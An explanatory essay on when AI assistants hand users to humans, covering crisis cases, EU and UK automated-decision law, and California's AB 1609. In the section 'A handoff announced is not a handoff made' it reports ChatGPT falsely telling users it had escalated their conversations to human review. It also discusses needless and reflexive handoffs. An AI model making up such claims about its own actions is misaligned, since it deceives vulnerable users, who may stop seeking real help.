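# When an AI assistant should insist on handing the user to a human

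## What does it mean for an AI assistant to hand a user to a human?

A handoff is any step by which an AI assistant moves a user, or the user's case, to a human. The assistant can be a general chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, or a narrower one that a bank or clinic runs on its website. The organization that offers an assistant to the public is its operator. In some handoffs, the assistant gives the user a phone number. In others, an employee joins the chat, and in a few, the case goes to someone the user never asked for, such as a parent or the police.

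Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She later died. The people best placed to help her were all outside the conversation. In another case, a man might tell a health app that his chest has felt tight for an hour and ask which antacid to take. He may need an ambulance, and the app can't examine or treat him. Or a customer might dispute a card charge with a bot that can look up the charge but has no authority to refund it.

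### Five forms of handoff

| Form | What happens | Who makes the contact | Does the user consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | The assistant gives contact details or advises the user to seek a person | The user | Yes: nothing happens unless the user acts |
| Offer | The assistant asks whether the user wants a person and stands ready to arrange it | The assistant or operator, after a yes | Yes: the user can decline |
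| Warm transfer | The assistant or operator connects the user and passes on the context | The assistant or operator | Usually, by asking for a person or accepting an offer |
| Pause with referral | The assistant stops work on one part of the matter and gives contact details | The user | Not to the pause, but the user still chooses whether to make contact |
| Third-party alert | Someone other than the user learns of the case | The operator | In advance, or not at all |

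The rows are ordered from weakest to strongest by how much control the assistant takes from the user. A stronger handoff is not necessarily more helpful. A warm transfer connects the user to someone who already knows their situation, while a pause with referral gives them a phone number and leaves them unable to discuss one subject with the assistant.

Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a help page for users, describes the simplest kind of referral. A banner in the chat points to helplines and to a tool for writing a personal safety plan. The user decides whether to call, the decision has no effect on their account, and Anthropic sends no part of the chat to the helpline. This protects privacy, but it also means that anyone who calls has to explain their situation again to a stranger.

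Consent gets harder with third-party alerts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that the user agrees to beforehand. An adult user nominates another adult, who must accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that an alert may follow. Trained staff then review the situation, and if they share the concern, the contact gets a short message with no chat details. The user must set this up while well enough to do so. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the setup may also be difficult for someone in crisis.

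Other alerts don't require the user's agreement. OpenAI contacts the parents of a teenager in acute distress unless the parents have opted out. It also alerts the police about some users who seem likely to commit violence, as O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI was not reporting self-harm cases to the police in September 2025, and cited privacy as the reason. The same article notes that a human therapist would have had a duty to report the danger Rottenberg was in.

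### Insisting, refusing and approving

Insisting means pressing for a human after the user has declined or ignored the offer. The assistant may only repeat the suggestion, or it may go as far as refusing to continue with that part of the problem without a human. Suppose the man with the tight chest says he would rather wait and see. An assistant that insists tells him again to call an ambulance, explains why, and may decline to help him pick an antacid in the meantime. It would still help him list his medicines for the ambulance crew. The Claude banner does not count as insisting in this sense, because the user can dismiss it and it then stays hidden for about two hours.

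Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texas graduate, died by suicide in July 2025 after hours of conversation with ChatGPT, and his parents are suing OpenAI. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera report in *‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’* that the parents are asking a court to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when suicide or self-harm comes up, and to require alerts to emergency contacts. The alert would be a handoff, but ending the chat would not be one on its own, because it doesn't bring in another person.

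A refusal also leaves the user without help. Kuznia and colleagues write that the first versions of ChatGPT, in 2022, were trained to answer questions about self-harm with "I can't answer that", whereas later guidance called for listening, encouraging the user to seek support and supplying crisis resources. A refusal that tells the user where else to go is a referral, though a limited one. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues set a minimum just short of a referral. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

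People inside a company may see human approval of an AI agent's actions as a handoff. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through other software.) *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a refund case in which an agent reads the order history, drafts a reply and proposes a credit. The credit exceeds a policy limit, so a reviewer edits the reply and changes the amount. The new amount exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer joins in. Once they approve, a different agent issues the credit. The customer never talks to either reviewer, and so has no chance to correct them if they misread the complaint.

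### Where the decision sits

The decision to hand over can come from the model itself, a separate program that reads the chat, or rules that the operator writes. One product can use all three.

In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic describes the first two. The company shapes how Claude replies to a distressed user through standing instructions at the start of every conversation and through training, which rewards replies that match human raters' preferences and the company's own view of how Claude should act. Separately, a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories, scans conversations on Claude.ai and shows the crisis banner when it detects possible suicidal thoughts or fiction about suicide. A novelist may therefore see the banner too.

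There is a good argument for using something outside the model, such as a classifier, because it has no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with. A model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, so a conversation that has gone wrong pulls the next reply in the same direction. Anthropic tested this in late 2025 by having newer models pick up real conversations with older Claude models partway through, including some that the older models had handled poorly. The older Opus 4.1 gave an appropriate response in only 36% of cases, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73% and Opus 4.5 in 91%.

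The same idea appears in software agents outside mental health. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, built a prototype in which a second, rule-based agent monitors the first for repeated actions, tasks that need human judgement and unusually long running times. When a rule is triggered, it gives a person the conversation, any partial results and an account of what went wrong. The prototype made only three handoffs in 517 runs, so it is useful as a design but provides very little evidence of how well such handoffs work.

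Operator rules are the least flexible way to decide when a user should go to a human, but often the most sensible. A bank can require that every dispute above a certain sum goes to an employee. Operators can also use rules to keep subjects out of the chat. Askell and colleagues say Claude should follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, for example. But they also say that, whatever the operator has written, Claude should by default point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. A suicidal passenger who writes to an airline's bot should therefore get an emergency number, though perhaps not much more.

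A general assistant often can't transfer a user to a person, so the most it can do is refer them to one. A service bot may have a transfer tool. Bots built with Microsoft Copilot Studio, for example, have one that sends the conversation and its history to an employee.

### A handoff announced is not a handoff made

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Ontario, came to believe that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT encouraged him throughout a conversation of more than a million words and 300 hours. Steven Adler, the researcher in the title, used to work on safety at OpenAI and read the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

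*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes in detail how Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ended. Once Brooks had seen through the delusion, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about it. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks was sceptical and pressed it. ChatGPT answered that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also raised one manually. When he asked for a status report a few hours later, ChatGPT wrote that the conversation was "marked for human review" as a serious incident.

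ChatGPT had made all of this up. It could not start a human review or see whether any automatic flag existed, and OpenAI confirmed this to Adler by email. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, had asked because ChatGPT's claims were so insistent that he wondered whether the company had added the feature since he left. He told Nolan that OpenAI did have classifiers that could detect how far ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that the rest of the safety process did not use their results.

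Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself to report severe psychological harm. After an automated screening message, the first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He asked for his case to go to the trust and safety team or the lawyers, and received general advice about AI errors. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, but got no further. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved responses to people in distress. Brooks has sued the company in Los Angeles, where he filed an *Amended Complaint* (2025).

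Shamblin's chats contain the same false promise. Weeks before his death, ChatGPT wrote to him that it was "letting a human take over from here". When he asked whether it could really do that, it replied that it could not and that the message appeared automatically. Kuznia and colleagues report that the promise appeared again on his last night. According to the family's suit, no such feature seems to exist. A false promise of a handoff is arguably worse than no handoff at all, because a user who believes a person is coming has a reason to stop looking for one.

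A handoff therefore has to be judged by something other than what the assistant says. For a referral, the number has to work and somebody has to answer it. For a transfer or an alert, a person has to have received the case. Shahid and colleagues propose that systems log each escalation as its own event, separate from a timeout or a silence, which would let an auditor check whether anything happened. Even a genuine transfer can fail at the last step, because reaching a person, as Brooks's emails did, doesn't ensure that the person understands the case. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) observes that the documentation for Copilot Studio covers how the history reaches the employee but doesn't describe any check that the employee has understood it.

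In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. Being clear has meanwhile become more complicated, because a warning that a trusted contact may hear about the danger is true only if the user has enrolled one. The assistant therefore needs to know whether the user has done so.

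### Missed and needless handoffs

An assistant can get the decision wrong in two ways. A missed handoff occurs when a case needs a human but doesn't get one. A needless handoff occurs when the assistant sends a human a case it should have handled itself.

Chatbots and the people who review their conversations can notice a problem and still miss a handoff. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) covers research that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to direct users to help. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a user who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account and closed it, but saw no credible and imminent planning and did not alert the police. The company has since loosened its criteria because a user may never discuss the target, means and timing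 of an attack in a chat. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today.

Anthropic says it would rather show its banner to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does, and OpenAI says the same about alerts to parents. The banner is easier to defend because a user can dismiss it in a second, while a mistaken alert reveals something about a teenager to a parent, which can't be undone.

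Easy handoffs can also do harm when an assistant makes them by reflex. Askell and colleagues consider a rule that Claude always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up. They worry that training Claude to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person could teach the model to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

Needless handoffs are also easy to undercount. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests that touched on suicide, such as questions about prevention research. That figure leaves out replies that answer the question but add an unwanted helpline number. It also leaves out banners, because the tests examined only the model's replies. An assistant's handoff threshold, meaning how sure it should be before it hands the user over, depends on how much harm each error would do, and a needless police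 visit harms the user far more than a needless banner does.

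## When does the law entitle someone to a human decision?

Operators mostly decide whether to offer a handoff, but the law removes that choice for some decisions. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision has serious consequences for them. This rule covers an assistant that turns down a loan application, but generally not one that mishandles a conversation with a suicidal user.

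### How Article 22 works

The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The CJEU is the EU's highest court, and this was its first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The judges split the rule into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There is a decision about a person.
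2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess things like someone's finances, health or reliability.
3. The decision has legal effects for the person, or affects them to a similarly significant degree.

The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human involvement.

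When all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The CJEU called this a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same safeguards. Automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

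Under Article 22, a human has to make the decision unless an exception applies. If one does, a machine can decide, and a human gets involved afterwards if the person asks. Most of the recent political argument is about how often people should get only human involvement after the decision.

### Credit scores as decisions

OQ, a woman in Germany, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA passed negative information about her to the lender. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

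The CJEU disagreed, holding that producing a score is already a decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. The German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is low. The judges worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency could say that it had not made the decision, while the lender, which had, would not know how the score was produced.

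The court returned to the subject in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The explanation matters for a handoff because it's hard to contest a decision without knowing what it was based on.

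### What counts as a human decision

An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" as a token gesture. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which four Uber drivers lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overturn the automated result.

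The two reviewers in the CHAP protocol's refund example would do better on authority, but no better on hearing the person affected. A later section covers whether reviewers with all the right powers make good decisions.

### A loan refusal, explained or issued

Suppose a bank runs an assistant on its website. In one case, a loan officer considers an application and turns it down, and the assistant explains the refusal to the applicant. In the other, the applicant enters their income and debts in the chat, the assistant fetches a credit score, and a refusal appears a few seconds later.

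| | The assistant explains a refusal | The assistant issues a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Yes, the loan officer's | Yes, the one in the chat |
| Is it solely automated? | No, if the officer really weighed the case | Yes |
| Is the effect significant? | Yes | Yes |
| Does Article 22 apply? | No | Yes, so the bank needs an exception |
| What must the bank offer? | Nothing under Article 22 | At least a human reviewer, a chance to give one's side and a way to contest the refusal |

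In the second version, the applicant needs someone who can look at the whole file and reverse the refusal. A phone number for the call centre is not enough if the person who answers can only read out the score. A warm transfer would be the natural way to put the applicant through to someone with that authority, but the law doesn't require one.

The first version is less safe for the bank than it looks, because if the loan officer follows the score almost every time, the score may itself be an automated decision by the credit agency, as in *SCHUFA*. The assistant would then mislead the applicant by saying that a member of staff made the decision. It could also invent a reason, because language models are good at producing plausible explanations. An applicant who is told that their income was too low won't think to check whether the agency has confused them with someone else. *Dun & Bradstreet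 Austria* requires that applicants be told the principles actually applied, so the assistant should base its explanation on the record of the decision.

In an intermediate case, the assistant might tell someone that they would probably be refused a loan, and they might then not apply, so no one formally refuses them. The CJEU reads "decision" broadly enough that this could arguably count as one, especially if the assistant had first worked out a personal score. General information about the bank's lending criteria would be much harder to bring under Article 22.

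### Decisions, not conversations

An assistant mostly answers people, and an answer usually isn't a decision about the person who asked. Even in Europe, Article 22 would not have entitled Sophie Rottenberg to a human when she told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. The conversation mattered enormously, but the software wasn't deciding her legal position or her access to anything. Likewise, if a health app suggests an antacid to the man who asks about his tight chest, it has given him bad advice but hasn't made a decision about him, so any legal claim would have to rest on other rules.

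A confused customer is in a similar position. A bot that misreads a question about a card charge and links to the wrong form has not made a decision. Rejecting a claim for a small refund is a decision, but its effect may not be significant enough to entitle the customer to a human decision. Any right to reach an employee in such cases has to come from consumer law, which the next section covers.

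Article 22 is more relevant to third-party alerts, where it could be used to challenge a handoff. Suppose a classifier flagged a user as suicidal and the system sent police to their home without anyone checking. That would plausibly be an automated decision with a significant effect, and it would rest on health data. A review by trained staff, like the one OpenAI promises before it alerts a trusted contact, makes such a challenge much harder, provided the staff actually consider the case. Article 22 therefore gives people some protection against automated interventions, but very little when an AI fails to get them help.

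### The EU's attempt to loosen the rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. It would also loosen the contract exception, so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

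The second change matters because, as Turki explains, the availability of an equally effective human alternative can currently count against a claim that automation was necessary. Businesses reasonably object that a human could in theory make almost any decision that a computer makes, so a strict reading leaves the contract exception with very little to cover. An online lender that promises an answer in seconds can't know whether its whole product is lawful. Industry groups therefore welcomed the change as a clarification. The Commission estimates that the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

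Opponents of the Digital Omnibus think it would weaken the safeguard in Article 22 of the GDPR. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. In a separate position paper, EDRi (2026) argues that some of the GDPR changes should be abandoned and that others need a full legislative proposal and a proper democratic debate.

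In work for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tested the proposal on four past workplace cases, including the Uber case. Turki reports that they concluded the proposal would have strengthened Uber's position, because the company could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though a person could have made the same decisions.

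The Commission's change would be a real but limited loss for workers. It would keep the safeguards that come with the contract exception, so a driver could still demand a human review after losing the account. But the driver could no longer argue that a human should have looked at the case before the account was closed, and a few weeks without work can be very costly for someone who lives on fares.

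The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, first appeared to reject the idea. Its first compromise was the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. In March, EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes to the structure of Article 22 seemed to be gone.

The Council then revived half of the proposal, keeping the form of the right but softening one of the tests for setting it aside. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, keeps the prohibition with its limited exceptions. It also describes a recital, a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the revised text of 21 May, restores the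 right not to be subject to such automated decisions and retains this recital. It adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive.

The EU's data protection authorities had some influence on the redrafting. They delivered a joint opinion on the package on 10 February, and the presidency considered it further for its April text on the recommendation of several governments. Much of the public attention went to the authorities' opposition to narrowing the definition of personal data.

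Barczentewicz (2026) favours reform but objects, in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, that the Council is cutting back the changes to the law itself while expanding the recitals. He argues that this leaves more power with regulators who already read the rules too strictly. His criticism is of the package in general, but it fits Article 22 well. A lender that relies on a recital has a good argument, but not the certainty it wanted.

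The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Members have many amendments to consider. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, covers more than 1,000 on the GDPR and online privacy. Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text only once Parliament has settled its position.

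White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* doesn't mention Article 22, so the spring drafts remain the best guide to the Council's view of it. The original Article 22 still applies for now.

### The AI Act adds oversight and explanations

The EU's AI Act contains two related rules, but neither gives people a right to a human decision. The first, Article 14, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that a human can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. But the duty concerns the product, so an applicant who is refused credit can't use it to demand a conversation with the overseer.

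Article 86 gives individuals who suffer a significant adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system the right to ask the organisation using it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 can apply when a human made the final decision with the AI's help. But it doesn't require anyone to reconsider the case.

A separate part of the omnibus has already changed when the high-risk obligations, including Article 14, take effect. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Parliament backed the change in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances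 EU AI Act changes* covers the agreement behind the new dates.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 seems to stand. It's less clear how useful it will be at first, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems are among those postponed.

### Britain and the United States

Britain has gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions by automated means without relying on one of the three old exceptions. They still have to tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no meaningful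 human involvement, and ministers can further specify what counts as meaningful.

Under British law, then, the applicant in the bank's chat is entitled to a human after the refusal but usually not before it. The quality of the handoff matters more as a result, because it's the main protection left. An assistant that hides the review option, or sends the applicant to an inbox nobody reads, takes away most of what the law gives them.

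The United States has no general right to a human decision. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give reasons when it refuses credit, but a machine can still make the decision. Several states, including Virginia, let residents opt out of profiling used for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Since July 2025, Minnesota residents have also been able to question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it and have the decision re-evaluated if the data was wrong, but the law doesn't require a human to do the re-evaluation.

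The clearest right to a human decision now in force is in California, and it covers only health insurers' refusals of care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, a licensed physician or another qualified health professional has had to make that decision. An AI system can help process the request but can't refuse it.

California has also adopted broader privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must comply with from January 2027. They let people opt out of automated technology in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing and jobs. In many cases, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the result.

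Colorado's 2024 AI law included a similar right to appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then appears to have replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. Either way, it is a poor example of an established American right to human review.

### Should there be a general right?

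In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued against such a right. He wrote mainly about government use of machine learning in areas such as welfare and bail, and considered four possible justifications for the right.

The first argument for a general right to a human decision is accuracy, but humans make many mistakes too, and a well-built system may make fewer. The second is that people deserve to take part in decisions about them and to hear the reasons, but human officials often provide neither, and their real reasons can be as hard to inspect as a model's. The third is that machines judge people as members of groups, but humans do this too. The fourth is that automated decisions can harm people outside the decision, which may justify limits on particular systems but not a general right.

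Huq's alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Roughly, the system should meet a good standard of accuracy and fairness, and people should be able to go to court if it does not. On this view, the refused loan applicant can demand a sound scoring system but has no special claim to a human.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban draw on the due process tradition to argue that individuals need a way to challenge AI decisions about them, and that rules for the system as a whole are not enough. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a more basic case for human judges in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, a judge should be someone who could one day be in the position of the person being judged, which rules out a machine, however accurate it is.

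Huq's argument is strong against a rule that a human must make every decision first, because such a rule would be expensive and would sometimes replace a better decision with a worse one. It is much weaker against a right to human review afterwards. Suppose a credit agency has attached a stranger's debt to an applicant's file. The scoring system can be well calibrated across a million people and still be wrong about this one, and its average performance won't reveal the error. The applicant knows the debt isn't theirs and needs someone who can hear that, check it and change the result.

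Huq could answer that software might check the file as well, and for a simple mix-up it probably could. Automating a review is harder when the applicant raises an objection that nobody designed the system to consider, such as that an abusive partner ran up the debt in their name.

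## When must a business let a customer reach a person?

A customer who disputes a small card charge usually has no right to reach a person under Article 22, but may have one under consumer law. A few recent laws require businesses to connect customers to an employee, whatever the problem. California's is the most detailed of those written with chatbots in mind.

### California's 15 minutes

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Rick Chavez Zbur, the state assemblymember who wrote the bill, got the idea after he waited hours on the phone to have a pharmacy fill a basic prescription and eventually went there in person, according to GovTech's *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent*, republished from SFGATE.

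The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California. It covers services only if the customer pays for them, so someone on the free tier of an app has no claim.

During its regular business hours, a covered business must give customers a simple way to ask for an employee wherever it provides customer service. A menu option is enough, and so is a commonly understood typed command or spoken request. The business must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

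- connect the customer to an employee within 15 minutes
- give the customer a specific time, within one business day, when an employee will call or connect with them.

The text appears to let the business choose between them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) describes an April version of the bill that gave that choice to the customer, who could also have picked text, email or phone. The final version drops both choices. A company can therefore respond to a request made at Tuesday lunchtime with an appointment on Wednesday morning and still comply, so the 15-minute limit is much less strict than the headlines suggest. Pharmacies can also choose to return the call within one business hour.

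After an employee picks up, the business must also try not to keep the customer waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time, or more than an hour in total. Without these limits, it could answer in the fourteenth minute and put the customer straight back on hold.

The 15-minute deadline doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A business also doesn't have to open a channel that it doesn't already offer on 1 January 2027. If it has no phone line by then, it can stay without one, provided customers can promptly reach an employee some other way. Allan Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team by email, so the deadline wouldn't cover even a paying Californian in his position.

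AB 1609 also doesn't require the employee to have any power to fix the problem. Unlike a reviewer under Article 22, a "customer service agent" in California only has to be a human who provides customer service. A business could comply by connecting the customer to someone who can only repeat the refund policy the bot gave.

AB 1609 has several exemptions, including for hospitals' communications about health care and for phone or water services that comply with the state's utility rules. It also exempts credit reporting agencies, so someone who finds a stranger's debt on their credit file can't use AB 1609 to reach a person at the agency and has to go through the dispute process in federal law.

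Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. These penalties are small for a company of this size unless a court counts each affected customer as a separate violation, and it is unclear from the text whether it should. A business also has a broad defence, because it meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance.

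### How five minutes became 15

The bill was originally much stricter. In January 2026, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced it as a right to reach a live representative within five minutes, by chat or phone. Zbur told SFGATE, in a report that GovTech republished, that lobbyists at one point asked for an hour. He eventually compromised on 15 minutes, and amendments on 14 April adopted that limit and added the words "good faith effort".

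Legislators removed other parts of the bill as they revised it. Early versions would have required businesses to run a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach anyone, and some online companies to offer phone support, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show. Legislators also removed a provision that let the attorney general write detailed regulations.

Business groups still opposed the result. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, wrote to senators in June on behalf of a coalition that objected to the operational and compliance costs. Internet.Works, which represents mid-sized technology companies, argued that the deadlines would push employees to work quickly instead of solving the problem. It also warned that companies might replace useful chatbots with static help pages, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service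 chatbots* (2026). The final law gives companies little reason to drop their chatbots, because its duties apply to large businesses whether or not they use one.

### Do fixed response times make sense?

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made a more basic objection in March, when the limit was still five minutes. Its *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) points out that demand for customer service rises and falls, and that businesses use chatbots partly to absorb the peaks. A fixed limit would make them employ enough people for the busiest hour, and those people would have little to do for the rest of the day. The foundation would prefer a standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a human or a machine.

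Zbur answers that customers have schedules too, and he wants someone who calls during their lunch break to be finished by the end of it. For surges in calls, such as after an earthquake, he points to the bill's exemption for emergencies. The Senate Judiciary Committee adds that the bill still lets companies use chatbots and applies only to very large ones.

The appointment option answers the objection about ordinary busy mornings, because a company can book callbacks for quieter hours. But it doesn't protect people who call on their lunch break, whom Zbur wanted to help. An earthquake exemption doesn't answer the objection, because busy mornings are foreseeable.

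Opinion surveys give some support to a short limit on waiting times. One company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers, quoted by the committee, found that 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group would wait 11 minutes or more. Many people may therefore go back to the bot if they face a 15-minute wait, although the survey is small and customer service bots have improved a lot since then.

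The foundation's alternative is hard to apply because someone has to decide whether a problem was resolved, and the company has an interest in counting doubtful cases as resolved. A customer who gives up after four useless answers can look the same in the company's records as one who got what they needed.

The foundation's point about enforcement is stronger. It noted that the bill didn't require companies to record or report how long people waited, so the attorney general would have to rely on complaints. The final law doesn't require this either, and it also drops the complaints process. Prosecutors could ask for a company's call logs, but only if they already had a reason to suspect the company.

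### Food delivery: a duty that starts when the bot fails

Another California law, AB 578, has applied to food delivery platforms since 1 January 2026 (Roche, 2026, *California Introduces Consumer Law to Increase Customer Expectations in Food Delivery Services*). Platforms must offer a way to contact a human, but they can use an automated system first. If that system can't deal with the customer's concern, the platform must make sure the customer can promptly connect with a person (California Legislative Information, *AB 578*).

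The law also requires a full refund when an order never arrives or the wrong one does, unless the platform determines that a failed delivery was the customer's fault. The two duties work well together because the person who answers a call about a missing order has a clear rule to apply. AB 1609, by contrast, lets customers reach a person but doesn't specify what they are owed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded that Uber, which owns one of the largest delivery platforms, and the state's labour federation supported the bill, while the trade group TechNet opposed it.

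### Spain and the European Union

Spain passed a general customer service law, Law 10/2025, in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. It covers large companies and, generally regardless of size, providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms. These companies can't offer only automated help, and callers can ask for a person. The target is to answer 95% of such calls within three minutes on average.

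Spain's limit is far shorter than California's but more sensible, because it applies to a company's calls as a whole. A company that answers slowly for ten minutes on a Monday morning doesn't break the law if it does well the rest of the time. This addresses much of the Reason Foundation's objection, and the company still can't put every customer off until the next day.

EU law has no equivalent general right to speak to a person. The Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to give contact details that let customers reach them quickly and communicate efficiently. German consumer groups sued Amazon for not showing a phone number before customers ordered, and in 2019 the Court of Justice held that the directive did not require Amazon to set up a phone line. Online chat or a callback service could be enough, as long as communication was direct and efficient.

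Since May 2022, an amendment to the EU directive has required sellers to provide both a phone number and an email address. But the rule is about being contactable, and nobody asked the court in 2019 whether a chatbot could answer customers. A company whose phone number leads only to a voice bot would struggle to argue that customers can deal with it efficiently if the bot can't solve their problem, but it would have a better argument if the bot were competent.

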